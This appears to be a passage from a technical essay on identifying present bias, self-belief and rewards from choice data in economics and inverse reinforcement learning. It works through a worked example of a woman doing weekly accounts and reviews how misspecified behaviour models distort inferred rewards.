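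Fang and Wang applied the idea to mammograms, which are unpleasant now and reduce the later risk of dying. The women in their sample were about 58 on average. In one version of the model, whether a woman's mother was still alive or had died after 70 could affect the woman's own later health and survival, but not her immediate payoff from a mammogram. A second version used the father. The estimates of β were 0.72 and 0.80, respectively, and the estimate of β̂ was 0.9999 in both versions, which means almost complete naivete.

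That last number should be treated with caution because it lies at the edge of the permitted range, where ordinary standard errors are unreliable. It also depends on small differences in behaviour. Making the women in the first version fully sophisticated raises the predicted share who have a mammogram only from 76.1 to 78.0 percent. In addition, a long-lived mother and a long-lived father both predicted a lower risk of dying, but women with long-lived mothers were less likely to have a mammogram and women with long-lived fathers were more likely to. This casts some doubt on the assumption that a parent's long life affects screening only through the woman's own survival prospects. A mother's early death might, for instance, make the examination more frightening or more reassuring.

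The theory behind the estimates has a more basic problem. In the published 2015 version, Fang and Wang claim that enough exclusion restrictions will determine β, β̂ and δ for almost all data sets that their model can generate. *A Comment on “Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting”* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) shows that their proof fails. The proof relies on the model having more equations than unknowns, which implies that almost no conceivable data set fits the model. The theorem that Fang and Wang use has no implications for the rare exceptions, which include all the data sets that the model generates.

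In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, three measurements all equal a₁ + a₂. This gives three equations in two unknowns, but no amount of such data reveals a₁ and a₂ separately. Similarly, having more weeks of accounts than unknown parameters does not guarantee that the parameters can be recovered. Abbring and Daljord show that Fang and Wang's argument does not establish that β̂ can be recovered from mammography records, but they do not show that recovering it is impossible.

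The results are firmer for sophisticated people. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, each exclusion restriction gives one polynomial equation in β and δ, and two restrictions normally leave a finite number of candidate pairs. A choice made one period before the end reveals only the product βδ, because the person multiplies the final period's utility by both factors. To separate them, the observer needs an earlier choice, which depends on how the person expects her biased later self to decide. The same paper reports that Mahajan and colleagues also recovered partial naivete, but in a three-period model and under particular exclusion restrictions.

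An estimate can be unusable even when the set of candidates is finite. The paper simulates a million people with a β of 0.8 and a δ of 0.5 who make choices over three periods. Across 100 such data sets, the estimates scatter along the curve βδ = 0.4. They are accurate for the product but poor for β and δ individually, because the two parameters enter the equations almost interchangeably.

Tsubota (2022), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, gets a single answer for sophisticated people from how their choices change as a final date approaches. The method needs at least 3J − 1 periods of data, where J is the number of situations a person can be in. Its estimate of β is also imprecise. For 10,000 simulated people over 16 periods, with a true β of 0.7, the standard error of β was 0.29, even though the search started close to the true rewards. The rewards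 were estimated very precisely. The woman's observer has data on only one person and needs to tell a β of 0.5 from one of 0.4.

Tsubota assumes that β̂ equals β and argues that β̂ could not otherwise be identified, because it determines perceived choice probabilities, which records of actions don't include. Mahajan and colleagues' result suggests that this isn't true in general, but it is roughly right for most data.

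All of these methods also require some aspect of the reward to stay constant. Tsubota's requires the reward to be the same in every period, because it attributes changes in behaviour to the approaching end. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions* notes that ordinary discounting also explains preference reversals, the classic evidence for present bias, if the value of an outcome can differ from date to date. An observer who lets the woman's payoff vary freely over time therefore can't treat even these reversals as evidence of present bias.

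### Purchases and prices

The same paper proposes that commitment demand is a more promising source of information than exclusion restrictions, and notes that nobody had yet formally used it to identify these models. Willingness to restrict one's later choices is closer to what present bias means. In the accounts example, a purchase gives information about β̂ if the observer already knows the payoff, the cost and β. Otherwise, it shows only that she expects to fail and cares enough to pay.

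When real people take up a commitment contract, it may not show that they expect self-control problems. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people. The researchers offered contracts to go more often and contracts to go less often. About half of those who took up a contract for more visits also took up one for fewer. Take-up had little relation to separate estimates of people's actual or perceived present bias. Information that made people more aware of their time inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts.

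The planner model can produce that last result, though it looks odd if commitment is a sign of awareness. With a penalty of 5 and a payoff of 10, the woman expects to need the deadline only if her β̂ is below 0.6, and to meet it only if her β̂ is above 0.4. If her self-belief falls from 0.55 to 0.35, she stops buying the deadline because she now thinks she would miss it and pay the penalty. An observer who reads each purchase as a sign of doubt would conclude that her confidence had returned. A guarantee does not have this problem, since it works however weak her self-control is.

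To measure the noise, the observer could borrow the idea of the contracts for fewer visits and also offer the woman a commitment not to do her accounts, which is never worth a fee to her. If α = 1 and she is certain that she would fail anyway, she buys this useless commitment with probability 0.27 at a fee of 1. After a fall in her self-belief alone, she buys the useful one with probability 0.73. The observer can use the rate at which she buys the useless one to judge how much of her other buying to discount.

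Asking for the most she would pay yields more than a yes or no. Let q be her own estimate of the probability that she will do the accounts unaided. The commitment changes something only if she would otherwise fail, so with a cost c, the most she would pay is

$$\text{WTP}=\beta\,(b-c)\,(1-q)$$

If she also reports q, the observer can divide the price by 1 − q to recover β(b − c) without knowing α. The three explanations give values of 2, 1.5 and 1.6. But different combinations of β and b can give the same product. A payoff of 9.2 with a β of 0.5 also gives 1.6, so a price alone cannot distinguish weaker self-control from a less valuable task. If she is sure that she will manage, 1 − q is 0 and the price contains no information about β or b.

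The formula also assumes that paying the fee hurts at once, but present bias applies to utility, not money. If a fee on Tuesday only reduces what she can spend next month, she discounts it by β too. The two βs cancel, and without noise the most she would pay is b − c, or 4, 3 and 4. This maximum depends on the payoff and not on her self-control, and she would buy at 1.75 in all three cases. To avoid this, the observer could replace the fee with something unpleasant that she feels on Tuesday, such as a few minutes of dull work.

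### What she says she will do

Of these measurements, only a stated prediction directly shows how a person imagines their future self. Fang and Wang mention in a footnote that Mahajan and Tarozzi, in a study of insecticide-treated bed nets, had discussed using people's expectations about their own behaviour to infer present bias.

The form of the question matters. In the economic models that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes, choices look random because the observer sees only part of what the person sees when she acts. On Wednesday the woman knows that she has a headache, and he does not. But on Tuesday she does not know it either, so her honest forecast is a probability. Write $\hat L$ for the log odds she predicts and L for the true log odds that she will do the accounts on a Wednesday without a commitment:

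$$\hat L=\alpha(\hat\beta b-c)\qquad\qquad L=\alpha(\beta b-c)$$

With α = 1, she would report 38 percent if her self-belief fell, 46 percent if the payoff fell and 38 percent if both her self-control and her self-belief fell. So a carefully stated probability gives a little more information than a yes or no. An observer can use it to infer β̂ only if they know the payoff, the cost and α. It never distinguishes a fall in self-belief alone from a fall in both self-control and self-belief, because the reported probability does not depend on β.

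A forecast can also be accurate even though β̂ is wrong, for example when someone has blamed the task rather than her self-control for her failures. People may also report what they intend or would like to do rather than what they expect to do. A prize for accuracy, as in the Munich experiment, only partly corrects this, because a person can earn the prize by making the forecast come true.

### Predicted and actual responses

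The observer can reduce both problems by comparing how the agent's forecast and her behaviour change with the incentive. A bonus of Δ paid later adds αβ̂Δ to the log odds she predicts and αβΔ to the true log odds. Neither change depends on the payoff or the cost, and the predicted change divided by the actual change is β̂/β.

| | Before the change | Self-belief fell | Payoff fell | Self-control and self-belief fell |
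|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted response per unit of bonus (α = 1) | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Actual response per unit of bonus (α = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Ratio | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.375 |

The ratio falls in one case, stays the same in another and rises in the third. The same comparison revealed overconfidence among experienced payday borrowers whose ordinary forecasts were accurate. But the ratio alone cannot show whether β̂ or β has changed. A fall from 1.3 to 1.1 could mean that she has become more realistic or that her self-control has improved.

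To separate those, the observer needs α, which he can get by shortening the work. Making the work one unit less unpleasant on the day raises the true log odds by α, since present bias does not discount immediate costs. Her actual response to a later bonus then gives β, and her predicted response gives β̂. The price of commitment gives b − c, and the ordinary rate at which she does the accounts gives βb − c, so he can solve for the payoff b and the cost c. Together, these measurements are enough to determine all five unknowns. This procedure follows directly from the planner model's equations, but no published study appears to have carried it out.

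The step with the shorter task is easy to leave out, but the other measurements may not be enough to identify a single description of her. If only her self-belief fell, for example, two complete descriptions fit all of those measurements exactly. In one, α is 1, β is 0.5, β̂ is 0.55 and the cost of the work is 6. In the other, α is 1.5, β is 1/3, β̂ is about 0.37 and the cost of the work is 4. The polynomial equations for β and δ likewise leave a short list of possibilities.

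The observer could also calculate the payoff without using the price of commitment, but that method is more sensitive to measurement error. He would divide the gap between her predicted and true log odds by the gap between her predicted and actual responses. With her true values, this gives 0.5/0.05 = 10. If he measures her actual response as 0.45 instead of 0.5, he gets 0.5/0.1 = 5 and concludes that she hardly values the accounts. The same error changes the estimate based on the price of commitment only from 10 to 9.9. For a sophisticated person, the method without the price fails because both gaps are zero.

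Her actual response to a bonus takes a long time to measure. A bonus of 4 would raise her true log odds by 2 if β is 0.5 and by 1.6 if β is 0.4. At α = 1, the observer would need about 250 Wednesdays with the bonus and 250 without it, or nearly ten years, before this difference reached twice its standard error. Her β could easily change in that time. A study of many people can measure an average response much faster, but it then shows only average changes. Tasks in which people choose how many hours or screens to complete also help, because each episode yields an amount instead of a yes or no.

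The comparison assumes that she knows how noisy her choices are. If she thinks her choices are more consistent than they are, her forecasts will respond too strongly to any incentive, and the ratio will overstate β̂/β. We can check for this by asking her to predict her response to the shorter task, because she would predict it correctly if β̂ were her only error.

### Measuring more than once

Fang and Wang, Tsubota, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions* all treat β and β̂ as constant, and the last two also set them equal, so their results don't apply directly to someone whose self-belief is changing. If an analyst fits a constant β̂ to a woman who was confident in her self-control for half the record and doubtful for the rest, the estimate may not match her belief at any point.

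The constant models imply that once the observer knows a person's present circumstances, her earlier choices should not help him predict the next one. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions* points out that researchers can test this prediction, and that it may fail because of lasting differences between people which the data do not record. A self-belief that depends on past failures would also make it fail. If last month's missed Wednesdays predict whether she buys this Tuesday on identical terms, something hidden has carried over, but the test cannot show whether it was her self-belief, her self-control or the payoff.

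Repeating the other measurements could separate changes in preference, self-control and self-belief. Suppose that each week, before the woman decides anything, the observer asks her how likely she is to do the accounts at the ordinary payoff and with a bonus, and the most she would pay for a guarantee. On the day, he picks at random whether she gets the bonus or a shorter task. He rarely lets the guarantee take effect, as in the Munich experiment, because he learns nothing about her self-control in a week when she is bound. If the payoff fell, her price would change but her predicted response to the bonus would not. If β̂ fell, her predicted response would fall too, and he would not have to wait ten years to see it, because she reports it directly. β is the only quantity he would still have to estimate from many Wednesdays, or from how her price changes with the payoff. As long as she is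 sure that she would fail, each unit of bonus raises the most she would pay by β.

Random assignment has an advantage over waiting for circumstances to change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of the Danish tax on new cars, which has varied so little that records alone cannot show how people would respond to a different tax. The woman's accounts have a similar problem if the payoff and the work never vary. Variation in the payoff doesn't help if it occurs only when her life changes, because her β̂ may change at the same time.

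Asking these questions may change what the observer wants to measure. Someone who writes down a forecast every Tuesday and falls short of it every Wednesday has a clearer record of her failures than most people keep. Carrera and colleagues changed people's demand for commitment just by giving them information. To test for this effect, the observer could ask questions only in randomly chosen weeks and compare her purchases after those weeks with her purchases after the others.

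## How much a model should allow to change

Few observers can question the woman every week and pay her bonuses at random. Most have only a record of her purchases and what she did on Wednesdays, and before fitting a model to it, they must decide which of the reward, β and β̂ can change over time. They will infer the wrong reward if they allow too little change, but almost any reward will fit the record if they allow too much.

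### When the observer fixes the self-belief

Suppose the accounts are worth 10 to her all year, her β is 0.5 and her α is 1. Her β̂ is 0.65 for the first 26 weeks and 0.55 for the last 26. If she treats her forecast as certain, she buys the commitment with probability 0.27 in the first half of the year and 0.73 in the second. On Wednesdays without a commitment, she does the accounts with probability 0.27 all year.

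An observer knows her β, the cost of 6, and the fee of 1. He assumes her β̂ never changes and infers the payoff and α from the whole year, in which she bought the commitment about half the time.

| Assumption about β̂ | Inferred payoff | Inferred α | Long-run value of the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.65 to 0.55 (correct) | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Always 0.5 (sophisticated) | 8 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Always 1 (naive) | 6 | 0.26 | 0 |

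Someone who always expects to fail buys a commitment half the time only if it is worth exactly its fee, so 0.5 × (b − 6) = 1 and the payoff b is 8. Doing the accounts on the day is then worth −2 instead of −1, and the observer has to halve α to explain why she still does them 27 percent of the time. Someone who always expects to succeed has no use for a commitment, so the naive model can explain her 26 purchases only as slips. It fits best when her choices are very noisy and the accounts are worth no more than the effort.

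More data of the same kind would make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. After one year, the sophisticated model's estimate of 8 has a standard error of about 1.1, so the 95 percent range still includes the true payoff. With ten times as much data, the standard error is 0.35 and the range excludes it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls this problem behavioural misspecification, meaning that the choices did not come from the assumed decision model. The inferred reward is still well defined, but it may not be the person's own. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites an earlier theorem by Skalse and Abate that a wrong model of behaviour almost always gives a wrong reward.

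The observer might notice that her purchases change halfway through and let the payoff change too, while keeping β̂ at 0.5. If he knows that α is 1, he can infer from the purchases alone that the payoff rose from 6 to 10. But with a payoff of 6, we would expect her to have done the accounts on about one of the 19 unbound Wednesdays in the first half of the year, and she did them on about five.

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) demonstrates a similar error with simulated agents that never change. Each agent has an impulsive system that likes doughnuts and a deliberate system that prefers a kale smoothie and incurs a penalty whenever it overrides the impulse. Agents that start close to the doughnut eat it, so a standard model with a single stable reward infers that they like doughnuts, even with plenty of data and the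 true discount rates. An assistant that relied on this model would offer a doughnut to an agent whose deliberate system would rather have nothing.

Peysakhovich also tries models that have both systems but are wrong about whether the impulsive one foresees being overruled. A model that assumes this foresight gets the order of preferences right even for agents whose impulsive system lacks it. The reverse mismatch gives the wrong order. So a small error in the planner model can be harmless in one direction and serious in the other, and an observer choosing between two planner models should check both directions.

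### What a learner's choices reveal

Allowing for learning removes one source of error, but the observer may still be unable to recover the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove what the observer can recover from two kinds of learner. Both kinds receive a reward after every action and gradually learn which actions are good.

For the first kind, they assume only that the learner's total shortfall compared with the best possible behaviour, f(T) after T steps, grows more slowly than T. An observer can then guess at each step that the learner's previous action was the best one. In the simplest case, with rewards between 0 and 1, an observer who follows these guesses has a total shortfall of at most 1 + f(T), which also grows more slowly than T. But he cannot in general learn anything else about the reward. For example, a learner who always takes the same action may value only that action or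 value all actions equally. Whatever the observer guesses, his total error grows in proportion to T under one of these two rewards.

The second kind of learner chooses by the softmax rule, with a known α, and her estimates of the reward approach the truth. Her poorer actions are now informative too, because she takes the worst ones least often. If $p_t(a)$ is the share of her past choices that went to action a, the observer's estimate is

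$$R_t(a)=\frac1\alpha\Big(\log p_t(a)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'}\log p_t(a')\Big)+\text{constant}$$

where n is the number of actions. Suppose her own total error grows no faster than √T and no action becomes vanishingly rare. Then his total error grows only slightly faster than √T, and his average error shrinks toward zero. Her early mistakes stay in the record, but they make up less and less of it. For this learner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave the corresponding guarantees for her choice probabilities and her best action as conjectures.

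The woman does not fit these assumptions, because she already knows the payoff and is learning about her self-control. Even after she has learned everything, what she does on unbound Wednesdays does not reflect her long-run view. However long the record, the formula would rate doing the accounts 1 unit below leaving them, although doing them is worth 4 to her in the long run. For tasks with several states, the guarantee also gives less weight to errors in states that the learner seldom visits. Someone who has settled into buying a commitment every week almost never reaches an unbound Wednesday, the state in which her self-control would show, so the guarantee puts almost no limit on the error there.

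### What each freedom costs

An observer who models her self-belief correctly still has to decide what else may vary. The standard errors below use the usual large-sample approximation for the same year of data and assume that he knows the cost, the fee and the week she stopped expecting to succeed.

| What he infers, besides α | Standard error of the payoff |
|---|---|
| A constant payoff, with β known | 0.6 |
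| A constant payoff and a constant β | 2.6 |
| A constant β and a payoff that may change when β̂ does | 4.0 before the change, 2.8 after |

In the last row, the 95 percent range for the earlier payoff runs from about 2 to 18, so he has learned almost nothing about it over the year. If β could also change, he would do even worse.

The simplest remedy is to hold the reward and β constant and let only β̂ change. This is reasonable for a weekly chore over a few months, but much less so over several years or as a tax deadline approaches. The observer can also test this assumption, because her choices on unbound Wednesdays don't depend on β̂. If she starts doing the accounts on half of those Wednesdays instead of a quarter, and the terms have not changed, something other than her self-belief must have changed.

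A stricter model lets β̂ change only in response to what she does. For the Bayesian learner who thinks her β is either 0.5 or 0.7, the observer then infers one starting probability instead of 52 weekly beliefs. This assumes that she notices her failures, blames herself for them as much as the model specifies, and learns from nothing else. A change in her purchases after several weeks of being bound would count against this assumption, because she saw no new evidence about herself in those weeks. So would a change after someone gave her information, as happened in Carrera and colleagues' gym experiment.

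A model that uses the past often predicts better, but better prediction does not show what the past has changed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets an animal's rewards and choices depend on its recent history. On simulated and real behaviour, this method outperforms models without that dependence. If an observer applied such a method to the woman, a reward that changed after every missed Wednesday could explain the same purchases as a falling β̂. He would then predict her purchases well but misjudge how much she values her accounts.

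### Few switches, slow drift or sudden change

If the reward has to change, the observer can still assume that it rarely does. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* gives an algorithm that provably explains the behaviour with the fewest possible reward changes. It works backwards from the last step, extending each period for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour in it, then starting a new period.

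This takes a lot of data. In simulations on a five-by-five grid, the true reward switched five times in 50 steps. The algorithm found all five switches with 8 million recorded paths, but an average of 3.5 with 1 million and 1.1 with 200,000. It never found too many, so a short record makes a person look more constant than she is. For the woman, if the observer already knows the date of the change and the two purchase rates, a year of purchases typically favours a single change over none by about 320 to 1, and half a year by about 18 to 1. He usually won't know the date or the rates. If her belief drifts a little every week, the number of switches he finds will keep rising as the record grows, which is a sign that the assumption is wrong.

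Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) instead let the reward change gradually in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*. They studied two groups of ten mice that moved freely through a maze for seven hours. One group was short of water and could find some in the maze. Their method models the reward as a weighted sum of a few fixed maps, such as one for the water spout and one for going home, and each weight follows a random walk. The method has no separate parameter for choice noise, because larger weights make the choices more consistent. A mouse that became more erratic would therefore look like one that cared less about everything.

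The random walk allows a different speed for each weight, though Ashwood and colleagues make all the speeds equal to keep the search manageable. Different speeds would be useful for modeling the woman if her self-belief can change in weeks while her values and her β change over years. But the observer's conclusion can depend on the speeds he chooses. Suppose he knows from her forecasts that β̂ times the payoff fell from 6.5 to 5.5 in one week. If he expects typical weekly steps of 0.05 in β̂ and 0.25 in the payoff, he attributes about 90 percent of the fall to β̂. If he instead expects steps of 1 in the payoff, he attributes about 37 percent to β̂. He could find out whether β̂ changes faster than the payoff by repeatedly asking her to predict her response to a bonus.

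Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume that an animal's goals change suddenly. In their model, the animal has a few fixed rewards and switches between them with constant probabilities, much as the woman switches between confident and doubtful in the two-state model. On the same maze data, this method predicted held-out behaviour better than the method of Ashwood and colleagues. For the thirsty mice, it found one reward for going to the water and another for returning to the entrance. Zhu and colleagues conclude that animals' goals probably change in steps.

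The scores are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear. In a simulated grid, their method also won when both methods were limited to a single unchanging reward, so part of its advantage comes from a better way of solving for the reward. The number of rewards is also partly a matter of judgement. In a third data set, from mice choosing between two water spouts, two and three rewards were both reasonable by their statistical criterion, and they chose three because it made more biological sense.

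The woman's purchases would reveal little about whether her self-belief changes gradually or suddenly. Even if her β̂ falls by only 0.01 a week, from 0.65 to 0.55, her purchase rate jumps in the week when β̂ passes 0.6 if she treats her forecasts as certain. The observer would need her to report an amount, such as a probability. Her reports would contradict slow drift if they moved a lot within one week, and switching if they moved in many small steps in the same direction.

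### Borrowing information from other people

Both groups of researchers pooled their maze data across mice. An observer of many people could likewise assume that everyone has the same α and learning rule, that their values of β come from a common distribution, and that each person has her own payoff. Pooling helps most with β, which would take years to measure in one person.

Pooling can also make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose everyone starts confident and has a 10 percent chance each week of becoming doubtful for good. Each person's purchase probability jumps once, from 0.27 to 0.73. The average across people rises smoothly and reaches 0.57 after ten weeks, when 65 percent have become doubtful. Zhu and colleagues' model allows only sudden switches, but the probability that a mouse was seeking water declined gradually when averaged over 200 paths.

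People may also differ in ways that the shared parameters rule out. If some people have long records, the observer can fit the model to each of them separately and check whether their estimates differ by more than chance. A correlation between payoffs and β would be a particular problem for a model that treats the two as independent. For example, people who value a task highly may have learned to do it without a struggle.

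### Testing the method on simulated people

Before fitting any of these models to a real record, the observer can use the model to simulate people facing the same options over the same number of weeks, then fit it to their simulated choices. If he cannot recover the payoff and the path of β̂ from these simulations, he has no reason to trust the estimates for a real person. Ashwood and colleagues ran such a test with 200 simulated paths on a small grid. They recovered the two maps and their changing weights accurately, after correcting for scale and other features that cannot be inferred from choices. But a model with three maps predicted held-out paths just as well as the true model with two, so they could not determine the number of maps from prediction alone.

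A recovery test should use a range of plausible parameters, because a method can work for one kind of person and fail for another. The test would also show which differences cannot be inferred from the woman's purchases. For example, if she treats her forecasts as certain, her purchases cannot be used to tell a β̂ of 0.5 from one of 0.55.

The observer should then fit each model to people simulated from every other model, as Peysakhovich did with his agents. This shows which of a model's estimates are distorted when people change in a way the model doesn't allow. In the table of inferred payoffs at the start of this section, for example, a fall in β̂ appeared as a less valuable task and noisier choices. If the observer later infers a low payoff and noisy choices from a real record, he will know that learning could have produced those estimates.

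### Weeks with changed incentives

Predictive accuracy is not enough to choose between models. The sophisticated model with a payoff of 8 and an α of 0.5 predicts that the woman will do the accounts on 27 percent of her ordinary unbound Wednesdays, and so does the correct model, so observing more of those Wednesdays can't distinguish the two. A method can also make excellent predictions without inferring a reward, as plain imitation did in Kim and colleagues' road games, where it gave the best predictions.

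The two models make different predictions once the terms change. With a bonus of 6, the correct model predicts she will do the accounts 88 percent of the time, and the sophisticated model predicts 62 percent. If the correct model is right, about 18 Wednesdays with this bonus will on average give odds of 20 to 1 in its favour. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) warns that a misspecified model can invalidate conclusions about counterfactual values, and an assistant that tries to change her circumstances relies on those values.

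*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* includes a test of this kind. The researchers inferred rewards from behaviour on an open grid, then used them to predict behaviour on a grid with added walls. The scores are log-likelihoods, so values closer to zero are better.

| Basis for the prediction | Score with added walls |
|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 |
| Changing reward built from a few shared patterns | −1.252 |
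| Old behaviour, repeated unchanged | −1.285 |
| One constant reward | −1.324 |
| Ashwood and colleagues' method | −1.355 |

The paper's method, in the second row, did almost as well as the true reward. Repeating the old behaviour did better than two of the three methods that inferred a reward. On another grid, where some cells were hard to leave, repeating the old behaviour still beat the constant reward but not Ashwood and colleagues' method. So when the setting changes, a reward that explains familiar behaviour can be worse than no reward. The agents were simulated, and their rewards combined a few patterns, which favours the method that assumes they do.

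Varying the setting can also help the observer learn a reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that a reward learned in several environments carries over to new ones, even if it is not fully determined, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences across the environments. Withdrawing the commitment in some weeks or moving the payoff date would change the consequences of the woman's actions, whereas a bonus changes only what they are worth. Such results take the planner model as given, however, so an observer who has misjudged her β̂ could still learn the wrong reward.

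He should hold back whole stretches at the end of the record, rather than single weeks at random, and write down each model's predictions before she faces the new terms. A flexible model can fill in a single missing week from the weeks on either side, because her β̂ was probably much the same. He also has to let the models continue learning during the test. A woman who succeeds several times with a bonus may become more confident, and a model that ignored this would predict badly for a reason unrelated to her reward.

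### Reporting what remains plausible

Several models will usually pass these tests. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) recommends asking which actions an agent might take across all models of the world that fit the data. An observer can treat the woman's reward the same way. He keeps every combination of payoff, β and β̂ path that predicts the changed weeks acceptably, repeats the analysis with other transition rules and assumed speeds, and reports the whole range of resulting payoffs.

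After her first purchase, for example, he gave a probability of 31 percent to a fall in the payoff, in which case the accounts are worth 3 in the long run. Under the other two explanations they are worth 4, so the average is about 3.7. An assistant given only this average would schedule the accounts ahead of another task worth 3.5, with no indication that the choice had a 31 percent chance of being wrong. Given the range from 3 to 4, it could put the accounts ahead of a task worth 2.5 and behind one worth 4.5, whichever explanation is true. Before ranking the task worth 3.5, it should find out whether she would still buy the commitment at a fee of 1.75.
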